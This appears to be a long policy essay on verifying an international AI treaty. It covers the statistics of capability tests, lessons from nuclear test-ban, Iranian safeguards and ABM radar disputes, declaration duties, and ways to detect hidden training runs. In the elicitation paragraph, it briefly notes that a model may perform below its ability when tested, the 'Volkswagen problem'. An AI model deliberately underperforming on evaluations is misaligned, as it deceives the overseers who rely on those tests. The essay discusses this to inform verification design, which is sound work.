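In one UK AI Security Institute test, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, an early release of Anthropic's Mythos, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. If a treaty set its threshold at a 50 per cent success rate, ten runs of each version would be far too few to show that the earlier one was below the threshold or that the later one was above it.

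The 95 per cent interval is roughly the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The last two rows of the table are invented to show the effect of more runs.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | just under 50 to 70% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53 to 67% |

A model that succeeds half the time will succeed three or fewer times in about 17 per cent of ten-run tests, and six or more times in about 38 per cent, so both British results could easily come from such a model. The results also do not show that the later version is better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

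A state accused because its model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs could correctly reply that the model's true success rate might be well below the 50 per cent threshold. If the true rate is 60 per cent, evaluators need nearly 200 runs to have a four-in-five chance of showing that it is above 50. They should fix the number of runs in advance, since a side that can stop whenever it likes the score will tend to stop when chance has favoured it. Even 200 attacks on one simulated network are weak evidence of how the model would perform on another. An agreement would need tests on several networks, ideally with active defenders, because a test on an undefended network overstates what a model could do to a bank.

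Evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. METR estimates the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model fails half the time. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate depends on having plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR had too few. Adding more is slow because someone has to design tasks that take experts days and then establish how long they take. Evaluators could not have applied a treaty threshold of 40 hours that spring, even by repeating the existing tasks a thousand times.

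Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. A model with a badly written prompt, no means of running code or too little computation may fail a task that it would complete with better support. Poor elicitation lowers scores, so a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one. METR lists full elicitation among the common elements of companies' safety policies. A model may also perform below its ability when tested, which is presumably why Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", a name that recalls the cars whose software recognised emissions tests.

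More runs reduce the statistical error but don't correct for poor elicitation. Ten thousand runs with a bad prompt would give a precise figure that was far too low. If one side's evaluators got 35 per cent and the other's got 60, each side could suspect the other of rigging the test, even if only their tools differed. Rival governments have had similar disputes about bombs.

### The 150-kiloton limit

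In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not come into force until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit. Neither could put instruments at the other's test site, so American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres.

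The magnitude *m* of an explosion on a seismograph rises with its yield *Y* (its power in kilotons) roughly as

m = a + 0.8 × log₁₀ Y

where *a* depends on the rock. The Americans knew *a* for their own site in Nevada, but the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the wave than the old, hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produced a reading about 0.35 higher if it went off in Kazakhstan. If an analyst used the Nevada formula, the estimated yield would be too large by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410.

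American officials made some allowance for the difference in geology, but many seismologists thought it too small. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Other scientists corrected for the rock and found that the seven largest Soviet explosions had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the government was testing right up to the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failure to account for the geology had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical matters, found in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

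Yield estimates still had random errors after they were corrected for the rock. *Statistical analysis of yield calibration curves at NTS* gives a typical error of about a factor of 1.2 for large explosions at the Nevada site, even though the Americans knew that site intimately. A test of exactly 150 kilotons could easily be measured as 125 or 180. The negotiators seem to have foreseen this, because the two governments had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

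The administration wanted a more direct measurement. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presents the case that distant seismic readings were not accurate enough and describes the alternative, an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses measure how fast it shortens. The technicians can then calculate the yield from that speed. The method requires people to be at the other side's test site before the explosion.

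In their history of the talks, Van der Vink and Paine think the objection to seismology was largely political. They argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in the readings as a fatal flaw because they wanted American testing to continue. There was also a real measurement problem, which took a joint experiment to settle.

On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both sides measured each explosion's yield with cables in the ground and its magnitude with distant seismographs, which let them check *a* for each site. Two years later the governments signed a new protocol, which let each side take cable measurements at the other's tests above 50 kilotons and use seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union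 had carried out its last nuclear test.

### A joint calibration for AI

Two governments could begin with an open-weight model, which neither has reason to hide. Each side's evaluators would run the same attack on the same simulated network 200 times, using their own prompts and tools, with the other side's experts in the room. If one team succeeded in 35 per cent of its runs and the other in 60 per cent, they would swap tools until they found the cause. After that, both would use the better set-up, and a later disagreement about a secret model would be much harder to blame on the method.

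The United States and China could also test each other's evaluators. Each side would train some copies of a harmless open model in an unusual skill, leave other copies alone and hand them all over unlabelled. If the other side's evaluators found the skill in 17 of 20 trained copies, both sides would have an estimate of how often those evaluators miss something, but only a rough one, since the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 62 to 97 per cent. The test would not require a treaty or access to anyone's best model, so it would be a reasonable project for the US-China dialogue even if nothing else came of the talks.

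A calibration for AI tests would go out of date much faster than one for nuclear tests. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one test to the next, so a correction from 1988 was still good in 1990. New AI models arrive every few months and may respond to quite different prompts and tools. A finished model can also gain abilities when somebody writes better software around it, whereas an explosion's yield can't change afterward. A finding that a model is below the threshold would therefore need to expire, perhaps after six months, and the model would then need a new test.

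Yield is also a single physical quantity, and the cable gave a second, more direct way to measure it. Nothing measures capability as directly. The trial with science graduates comes closest because it measures the danger itself, but its result depends on which graduates take part and how well they use the model. Two honest teams could still get different results after careful calibration. The agreement would need a rule for results near the threshold, such as a repeat test by a mixed team or, following the test-ban negotiators, some tolerance for results slightly above it.

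How much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, in which Moscow offered three inspections a year, Washington wanted seven, and they could not agree. According to the essay, neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly argued that a treaty with imperfect monitoring can still serve a country's interests if undetected violations would not matter much. A Soviet test of 180 kilotons would hardly have changed the military balance. A model slightly above a capability threshold may be just as unimportant, provided the parties set the threshold well below the level they really fear.

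The test-ban negotiators also had evidence that did not depend on the other side's cooperation. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so American seismographs recorded large Soviet tests without Moscow's consent. The two governments argued for years about how big the explosions were, but seldom about whether one had taken place. Evaluators of a frontier model can't measure anything until its owner gives them access, and better tests would not change that.

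## Why undeclared development becomes a breach

An outsider who can't test a hidden model may still be able to show that the data centre housing it exists. How much that proves depends on what the state has promised to declare. States may generally do whatever no rule forbids. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The same very probably applies to AI models. A government that trained a frontier model in secret in November 2026 would not, by that act alone, break any treaty known to be in force.

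Suppose satellites photograph a windowless building with its own electricity substation and room for 20,000 chips. Without a duty to declare, rival governments would have to argue that the building houses a frontier model, that the model is dangerous, and that its owner means them harm. The owner could reply that the building is used to forecast the weather, store tax records or rent out computing power to businesses, and any of these might be true. If the state has agreed to declare every site of that size, its accusers need to show only that the building exists, is large enough to count, and is not on the list of declared sites. They do not have to know what the model can do or why the government wanted it.

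Customs law works similarly. A traveller who enters the European Union with €10,000 or more in cash must declare it, and failing to do so is illegal even if the money was earned legally. The ICJ also treated the duty to notify as separate from any harm when it ruled on Uruguay's pulp mills.

### What an unexplained sign is worth

A declaration duty also makes suspicious signs more informative. Suppose other governments think there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a hidden frontier project, and then notice an anomaly, such as heavy electricity use with no known customer. A state with a hidden project would produce this anomaly 60 per cent of the time, and a state without one would produce it 10 per cent of the time.

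Out of 1,000 states like this one, 50 would have a hidden project, and 30 of those would show the anomaly. Another 95 of the 950 honest states would show it too. Of the 125 states with the anomaly, 30, or 24 per cent, would therefore have a hidden project.

Now suppose that honest states have declared their large data centres. Most oddities match a declared site, and only 1 per cent of honest states still show one that nobody can explain. That leaves between nine and ten false alarms beside the same 30 real cases, so the chance that an unexplained oddity is a hidden project rises to 76 per cent. The declarations produce this increase by ruling out most of the innocent explanations, without any improvement in the satellite images.

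All of these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Chance of a hidden project beforehand | Anomaly if there is one | Anomaly if there is none | Chance of a hidden project after the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% (no declarations) | 24% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% (full declarations) | 76% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% (careless declarations) | 39% |
| 5% | 20% (the cheat has a cover story) | 1% | 51% |
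| 1% | 60% | 1% | 38% |

The jump from 24 to 76 per cent depends on two assumptions. The first is that declarations do not help cheats. In practice, a cheat could declare the building as a weather centre or hide the training run inside a site already on the list. The second is that honest states declare nearly everything that might look odd. Intelligence agencies have their own large data centres for storing and searching intercepted messages. If the duty covered only frontier training, those sites would stay off the list and keep causing false alarms. The duty therefore has to cover large data centres in general, whatever their use, which some governments may not accept.

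Even at 76 per cent, about one accusation in four would be false, so an accusation is a good reason to request a visit but a poor reason to punish a state. The state's response to the request provides further evidence. If cheats refuse visits 80 per cent of the time and honest states 10 per cent, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 76 to 96 per cent. Without declarations, the same refusal would raise it from 24 to only 72 per cent.

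### Two Iranian plants and two deadlines

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows how much can depend on when a duty begins. Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement requires it to tell the agency about a new nuclear plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material goes in. The exact deadline is in Code 3.1 of a technical supplement called the Subsidiary Arrangements. The version Iran accepted in 1976 set the deadline at 180 days before the material was due to arrive. Under that version, a state could build a whole uranium-enrichment plant in secret and still meet the deadline.

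The IAEA's governing board changed the standard wording in 1992 to require states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. But the change applied only to states that accepted it, and Iran had not done so when the secret enrichment site at Natanz became public in August 2002. When inspectors first saw the site the following February, it had a pilot plant, with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and a main plant meant for over 50,000.

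The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) lists Iran's failures to meet its obligations. They concern about 1.8 tonnes of uranium materials that Iran imported in 1991, what it did with them, and where it kept and processed them. The list does not include building Natanz in secret. Iran also did not have to declare a workshop in Tehran that made centrifuge parts, because such a workshop is not a nuclear facility under the agreement.

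Contrary to common belief, Natanz may not have been entirely lawful. Iran planned to start testing single machines at the pilot plant in June 2003. If those tests were to use uranium, notice was due by the beginning of January at the latest, weeks before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA did not press the point, and the old rule was only that a state should "normally" give 180 days' notice.

Iran accepted the new wording on 26 February 2003. In March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old one. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA by letter that it was building another enrichment plant, which turned out to be inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the site publicly. Inspectors visited in October and found construction well advanced on a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges. No centrifuges had arrived, and Iran said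 that no nuclear material had either.

| Plant | Iran declared it | Due under the 180-day rule | Due under the modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant | February 2003 | By early January 2003, if the June tests were to use uranium | On the decision to build |
| Natanz, main plant | February 2003 | Mid-2004 at the earliest | On the decision to build |
| Fordow | September 2009 | Mid-2010 at the earliest | Second half of 2007 at the latest |

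Under the old rule, then, Iran declared Fordow at least nine months early, and under the new one it was about two years late.

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant perfectly legal. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified rule, so the government was free to drop it. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, replied that parliament had never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to other changes without asking parliament. The safeguards agreement also gives neither side a way to suspend the arrangements on its own. Acton's argument is much stronger on these points.

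The two sides also disagreed about dates. Iran said that work on the enrichment plant began in the second half of 2007, just after it had gone back to the old rule. Satellite pictures showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had started in 2006. The agency did not have to settle the dispute, because the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) found Iran's conduct "inconsistent with its obligations" even on Iran's own dates. Iran said it wanted a reserve plant in case Natanz was bombed. That may well have been true, but fear of attack did not excuse keeping the plant secret.

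Peter Crail of the Arms Control Association said in *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom* that the International Atomic Energy Agency had closed a possible loophole, in which a state builds in secret and, if caught, says its report was not due yet.

It is less clear how serious the breach was. Six months before Fordow was revealed, the IAEA's legal adviser said in the *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) that Iran's return to the old deadline went against the Subsidiary Arrangements. The adviser found it hard to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement's wording was broad and the IAEA had accepted 180 days as good enough for some 22 years. The law professor Dan Joyner went further and doubted that the Subsidiary Arrangements had any legal force, as Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) records. Fordow also violated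 a much clearer rule, the UN Security Council's order that Iran stop enriching uranium. The IAEA's board cited both that order and the late notice in a November 2009 resolution, reproduced by the United Nations (2009).

Iran had a weaker case when it kept inspectors out of a reactor under construction at Arak. It argued that a visit so early was not justified under the old deadline. The legal adviser answered that Code 3.1 governs when a state must submit its designs, but the right to check them is continuous and comes from the safeguards agreement itself. Refusing the visit therefore breached that agreement, while submitting designs late arguably did not.

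An AI treaty could avoid most of this by putting the deadline in its main text and ruling out unilateral suspension. The duty to report would also need to start early enough. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a report before a training run begins, so a government caught with 20,000 chips installed and no run under way could claim, as Iran did about its empty plant, that no report was due yet. The duty would be much harder to evade if it began with the decision to build the site or with the delivery of the chips. Outsiders will seldom know when a government decided to build, but visible construction shows that the decision has been made.

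A declaration can also contain too little detail to be useful. Iran stopped applying the modified rule again in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's bombing campaign began that day. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. An AI declaration should include the site's coordinates from the start, since inspectors may never get the chance to ask for them.

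### A radar facing the wrong way

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward. There they could detect an attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

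The radar was apparently an ordinary early-warning radar, though many in Washington thought it was meant to direct a missile defence in a nuclear war. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control historian Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, draws on the memoirs of two Soviet insiders. They described a radar that should have gone to the far north, near Norilsk, where the weather was brutal and there was nothing to support the builders. The defence ministry put it farther south to save money. The Americans were still right about the breach, because the rule concerned a radar's location and direction. Even prominent supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation.

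Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and this explanation kept the dispute going for six years. Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's staff, conceded in an internal note on 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Moscow kept to its explanation in public. Soviet officials also accused the Americans of breaking the treaty with a new radar at Thule in Greenland, as the talking points *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* set out.

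In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth and implied that the military had misled them. Katayev's note suggests that at least some of the party's staff had known for almost three years.

The builders could claim the exception for space tracking on their own authority, and outsiders could not tell what a radar was for before it was switched on. An AI treaty that exempted medical research or national security on the same terms would give a secret project an excuse. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft handles this better by allowing exemptions, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, only if two-thirds of the agency's executive council approve them. A state that had never asked for an exemption could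 hardly claim one after others found its data centre.

A state can also use a treaty's definitions as an excuse for not declaring a site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that developers may learn to spread one large training run over several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each. If the treaty required states to declare only sites with more than 10,000 chips, four such sites could train the hypothetical model described earlier and none would have to be declared. Accusers would again have to prove what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring even fairly small data centres, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings.

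### Evidence that only one government has

The existence of the Krasnoyarsk radar was easy to prove because the radar was, as Shevardnadze put it, as big as an Egyptian pyramid. A government can publish a photograph of a building without revealing much about how it gathers intelligence. Evidence about what happens inside usually comes from agents, intercepted messages or stolen files, and publishing it may reveal the source to the accused.

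A missile's range is much harder to establish from photographs than the existence of a radar, as the later dispute over the treaty on intermediate-range missiles showed. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, but kept most of its evidence secret. Russia denied the charge, and the NATO allies did not jointly declare it in breach until December 2018. A state with a hidden AI project might need much less time than that to complete it.

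In Iran's case, secrecy about the evidence also hindered the inspectors. Several governments had given the IAEA documents that seemed to describe work on nuclear weapons, and Iran called them forgeries. In its November 2009 report, the IAEA asked those governments to let it share more of the documents with Iran. An accused state that has not seen the evidence can plausibly say it has nothing to answer, and other governments may suspect that the evidence was fabricated.

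A declaration duty reduces the secret evidence that an accuser needs. An intelligence service trying to show that a project is dangerous might have to produce the project's own test results, which perhaps only a dozen people have seen. If it only has to show that a site is undeclared, it can give inspectors the coordinates without revealing how it got them. At Fordow, several governments had told the IAEA in confidence about the plant's design. Inspectors visited the plant, saw that the design matched, and could report what they had seen themselves.

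The method requires a right to visit sites that the state has not declared, which the state will be very reluctant to grant. It also works badly against a hidden run inside a declared data centre, because the site's existence is not evidence of a breach. A government that finds a secret site may also prefer to keep watching it rather than accuse the state publicly. American officials said in 2009 that they had known about Fordow, Iran's secret enrichment site, for several years.

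### Who decides that a state is in breach

Nobody had the authority to rule on whether the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. The treaty's joint commission could only discuss complaints, and neither side could outvote the other. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the U.S. government (1988) called the radar a significant violation. It was also considering whether to declare a "material breach", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In treaty law, this means a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end the agreement. The United States was judging its own complaint, and the dispute ended only because the Soviet Union admitted the violation.

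The IAEA has a more formal procedure. Inspectors report a possible violation to the director general, who passes it to the agency's 35-government board. The board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and, if it is, reports it to the Security Council. According to the legal adviser's 2009 statement, the agency's statute doesn't define "non-compliance", and finding it doesn't oblige the board to take any particular action.

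The board needs less evidence than a criminal court. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reviewed the board's past cases in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He found that members had never insisted on proof and had sometimes accepted grounds for suspicion. Under Iran's agreement, the board can also act if the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. If a state shuts inspectors out, the board can therefore report it to the Security Council even if nobody knows what it is hiding. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its agreement, and also found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted.

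Proving that a state failed to declare something does not require proving intent, but intent matters when governments decide how seriously to take the failure. In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly made small quantities of material usable in weapons. The board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known, noted that the work had stopped, and made no finding of non-compliance. An AI treaty would need to allow similar leniency toward a government whose company had deceived it. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a party that reports a forbidden run must also halt it, and doing both promptly would be good evidence of innocence. A dishonest government could still blame a company for a government project, but it would have to stop the project to do so.

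The same discretion can cause delay. Inspectors reported Iran's failures in 2003, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. An international commission said the delay had put the agency's credibility at risk, and urged it to keep to technical judgements and leave the politics to the Security Council. Jenkins defends the board, arguing that it waited deliberately because Iran had offered to suspend enrichment and most members wanted to give diplomacy a chance. He also opposes a precise definition of non-compliance, since a serious case might fall outside it. Jenkins is a former ambassador who worked in the system he is defending, but his point about diplomacy is fair.

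The commission's advice seems better for AI, at least for the first stage. Inspectors can check whether a data centre exists, how many chips it holds and whether it is on the list, all without judging anyone's motives. The United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council, and they are unlikely to let a board of other governments outvote them, but they might accept a technical body that could only report facts. If a state had not admitted inspectors to a suspected site within, say, 14 days, the body would have to tell every party, and no vote could stop it. Each government would then judge for itself whether the state was in breach and how to respond.

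## How a hidden project could be detected

A state that wants to train a frontier model in secret can install the chips in an undeclared data centre, or it can use a declared one and lie about what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats these as separate problems, since a method that exposes a hidden building may be useless against a hidden training run in a known one. It also points out that a careful cheat will choose whichever route carries less risk. An agreement's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly its chance of catching one on the route where detection is less likely.

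### How large a secret project has to be

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 100 days takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100, it needs about 29,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The 29,000 chips would need about 35 megawatts, or about 40 with less efficient cooling. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period needs about 290 chips and no more than 0.4 megawatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses.

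| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Time on one site with 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.35 MW | 6 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | 8 weeks |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 35 MW | 19 months |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 350 MW | 16 years |

A government that is willing to wait needs fewer chips, as the last column shows, but one that wants to overtake a rival will probably not wait 19 months.

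A hidden project also needs less power as technology improves. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends held, the power needed for the same capability would fall to about a fifth each year. A capability that took 35 megawatts when states signed a treaty would take about 7 a year later, 1.5 after two years and 0.3 after three. The estimates are from 2024 or earlier, and a hidden project might not get the newest chips. Even so, a compute threshold that inspectors can police at the start may cover the wrong projects within a few years.

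### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Chip accounting records who owns each AI chip and where it is, from the factory until somebody destroys it. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors there could record serial numbers, and every later owner would report sales and moves to a register. Other inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were present.

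Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre has declared 20,000 chips and 200 of them have gone to a secret project. If inspectors look for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

Errors in the records are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. If the true figure was 2 million and honest mistakes affected one chip in 200, about 10,000 chips would have wrong entries. The 29,000 chips needed for a 10²⁶ run would still be noticeable, but the 290 needed for a 10²⁴ run would be indistinguishable from the errors.

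Accounting of this kind has helped to expose a weapons programme. In 1995 United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for much of it. Iraq admitted that summer that it had produced biological warfare agents.

Scher and Thiergart think governments with the political will could set up a chip register within a year. When they wrote, they knew of no central tracking of the millions of chips already sold, and registering those would be much harder than registering new ones. A register would also miss chips made in an undeclared factory, and consumer hardware if developers learned to train large models on it.

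Chips could eventually report their own location. A signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, so a chip that answers a server faster than that must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer. Scher and Thiergart think chips that secure are at least two years away.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects to the whole approach, accusing both Washington and Beijing of treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap rather than as a general-purpose capability. This is a good objection to counting models, because anyone with a model's file can copy it. It has less force against counting chips, although a chip count doesn't show what people use the chips for.

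### Satellites and electricity

Analysts can use satellite images to find large buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and to work out when construction began. Infrared images show waste heat, and electricity records may reveal a large unidentified customer. Governments and private companies already do this, usually without asking the country they are watching.

These methods show very little about what the chips inside a building are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but not which computations it runs. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, because a determined state could evade them.

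Scher and Thiergart think analysts might be able to find data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips, or about 60 megawatts at the rate used above. The 10²⁶ run would need somewhat less than that. They also cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so the site would be one of many. If the state divided the run among six sites, each would need about 6 megawatts and look much like an ordinary commercial data centre. Splitting the run would make it less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart argue that a state that had decided to cheat could easily afford even a 30 per cent increase in cost.

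Satellites are therefore best at detecting large, rushed projects. A list of declared sites also helps analysts greatly, for the reasons given in the discussion of unexplained signs.

### Inspection and the dispute of 1963

Inspectors at a declared site can count chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans. Nuclear inspectors already make such comparisons, partly to look for hidden rooms. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, proposing that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. That seems plausible for the buildings where the inspectors work, but a secret project may be in another building.

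Inspectors need to visit undeclared sites to find a hidden project, and the test-ban talks broke down partly over the number of such visits. Seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send people to look. The Soviets regarded the visits as a cover for spying. The Americans lowered their request from as many as 20 visits a year to seven. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had said a few would be enough, which the negotiator denied.

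In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes were the category that required intrusive verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) warns of a similar outcome for AI, in which states agree on what the rules should be but an agreement is infeasible because compliance is too hard to verify.

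The quality of the leads matters more than the number of visits. Suppose that in one year 40 sites look suspicious and one of them houses a secret project. If inspectors choose at random, three visits give them a 7.5 per cent chance of reaching the right site, and seven give them 17.5 per cent. If other evidence cuts the list to ten sites, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Halving the list raises the chances as much as doubling the number of visits, and governments can often narrow the list without the other side's permission.

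The Soviet fear of spying had some basis. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* describes a trade-off between transparency and security in any monitored agreement, because the access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses. Daley applies this to AI data centres, where an inspector might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Governments have accepted comparable risks. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although either could have used this information to choose targets.

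### Monitoring declared computers

Monitors at a declared data centre would have to establish what the chips did, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this without requiring the developer to hand over the model.

One method works like a financial audit. The operator records every large job, with its code, data and intermediate results, on machines that both sides trust. The verifier picks segments at random, runs them again and checks that the results match. If a tenth of the recorded segments were false, 30 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Power meters give an estimate of the chips' total work, and the declared jobs have to account for nearly all of it.

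An operator could hide computation within the meters' margin of error. Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days, and its meters are accurate to within 10 per cent. The operator could conceal the work of 10,000 chips, which is enough for 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With meters accurate to within 1 per cent, it could still conceal 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips could also keep their own logs, which would be more precise, but only if the state that owned the chips could not tamper with them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They report several cases of a single researcher with little money defeating a leading company's hardware security. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices attached to existing chips may be better, because engineers can design them for security alone and the two sides can examine them together.

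Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure for sites that only answer users' questions. Engineers would link the chips in groups of, say, 128 and allow very little data to pass between groups. The connections between groups could carry answers, which are short pieces of text, but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange in training.

Most of these detection methods are still under development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in late November 2026, divides the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also say in the paper that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Having Chinese and Western researchers write the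 paper together is useful in itself, because neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to trust monitoring equipment that only the other's experts have designed.

### Which thresholds states can police

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP looks enforceable with the methods above, though not easily. A secret project of that size would need about 1.5 per cent of a year's H100 production at the 2024 rate, and either a conspicuous site or several smaller ones. At 10²⁵ FLOP, satellites are of little use, and detection depends almost entirely on chip accounting and on people disclosing the project.

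A 10²⁴ FLOP training run is very hard to detect. Its 290 chips would cost less than $9 million, and the hidden work could fall within the meters' margin of error at a single large data centre. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues helps by setting a limit of 16 unmonitored H100s. An undeclared site with 290 chips would therefore break the rules before training began, although somebody would still have to find it.

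A low limit can still be worthwhile even if states cannot catch every small violation. Suppose they forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, can reliably detect those above 10²⁶, and believe that real danger starts at 10²⁷. A run small enough to escape detection would then also be below the level they consider dangerous. The gap between the detectable and dangerous levels would shrink as algorithms improved, so the parties would have to keep improving their detection methods or reduce the amount of hardware that states may keep unmonitored.

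### People who know about the project

Engineers, managers, builders and suppliers can all reveal a hidden project, whatever its size or location. They can do so through whistleblowing or interviews, neither of which requires new technology. Staff may give something away by accident in an interview, for example if two colleagues describe the same week differently.

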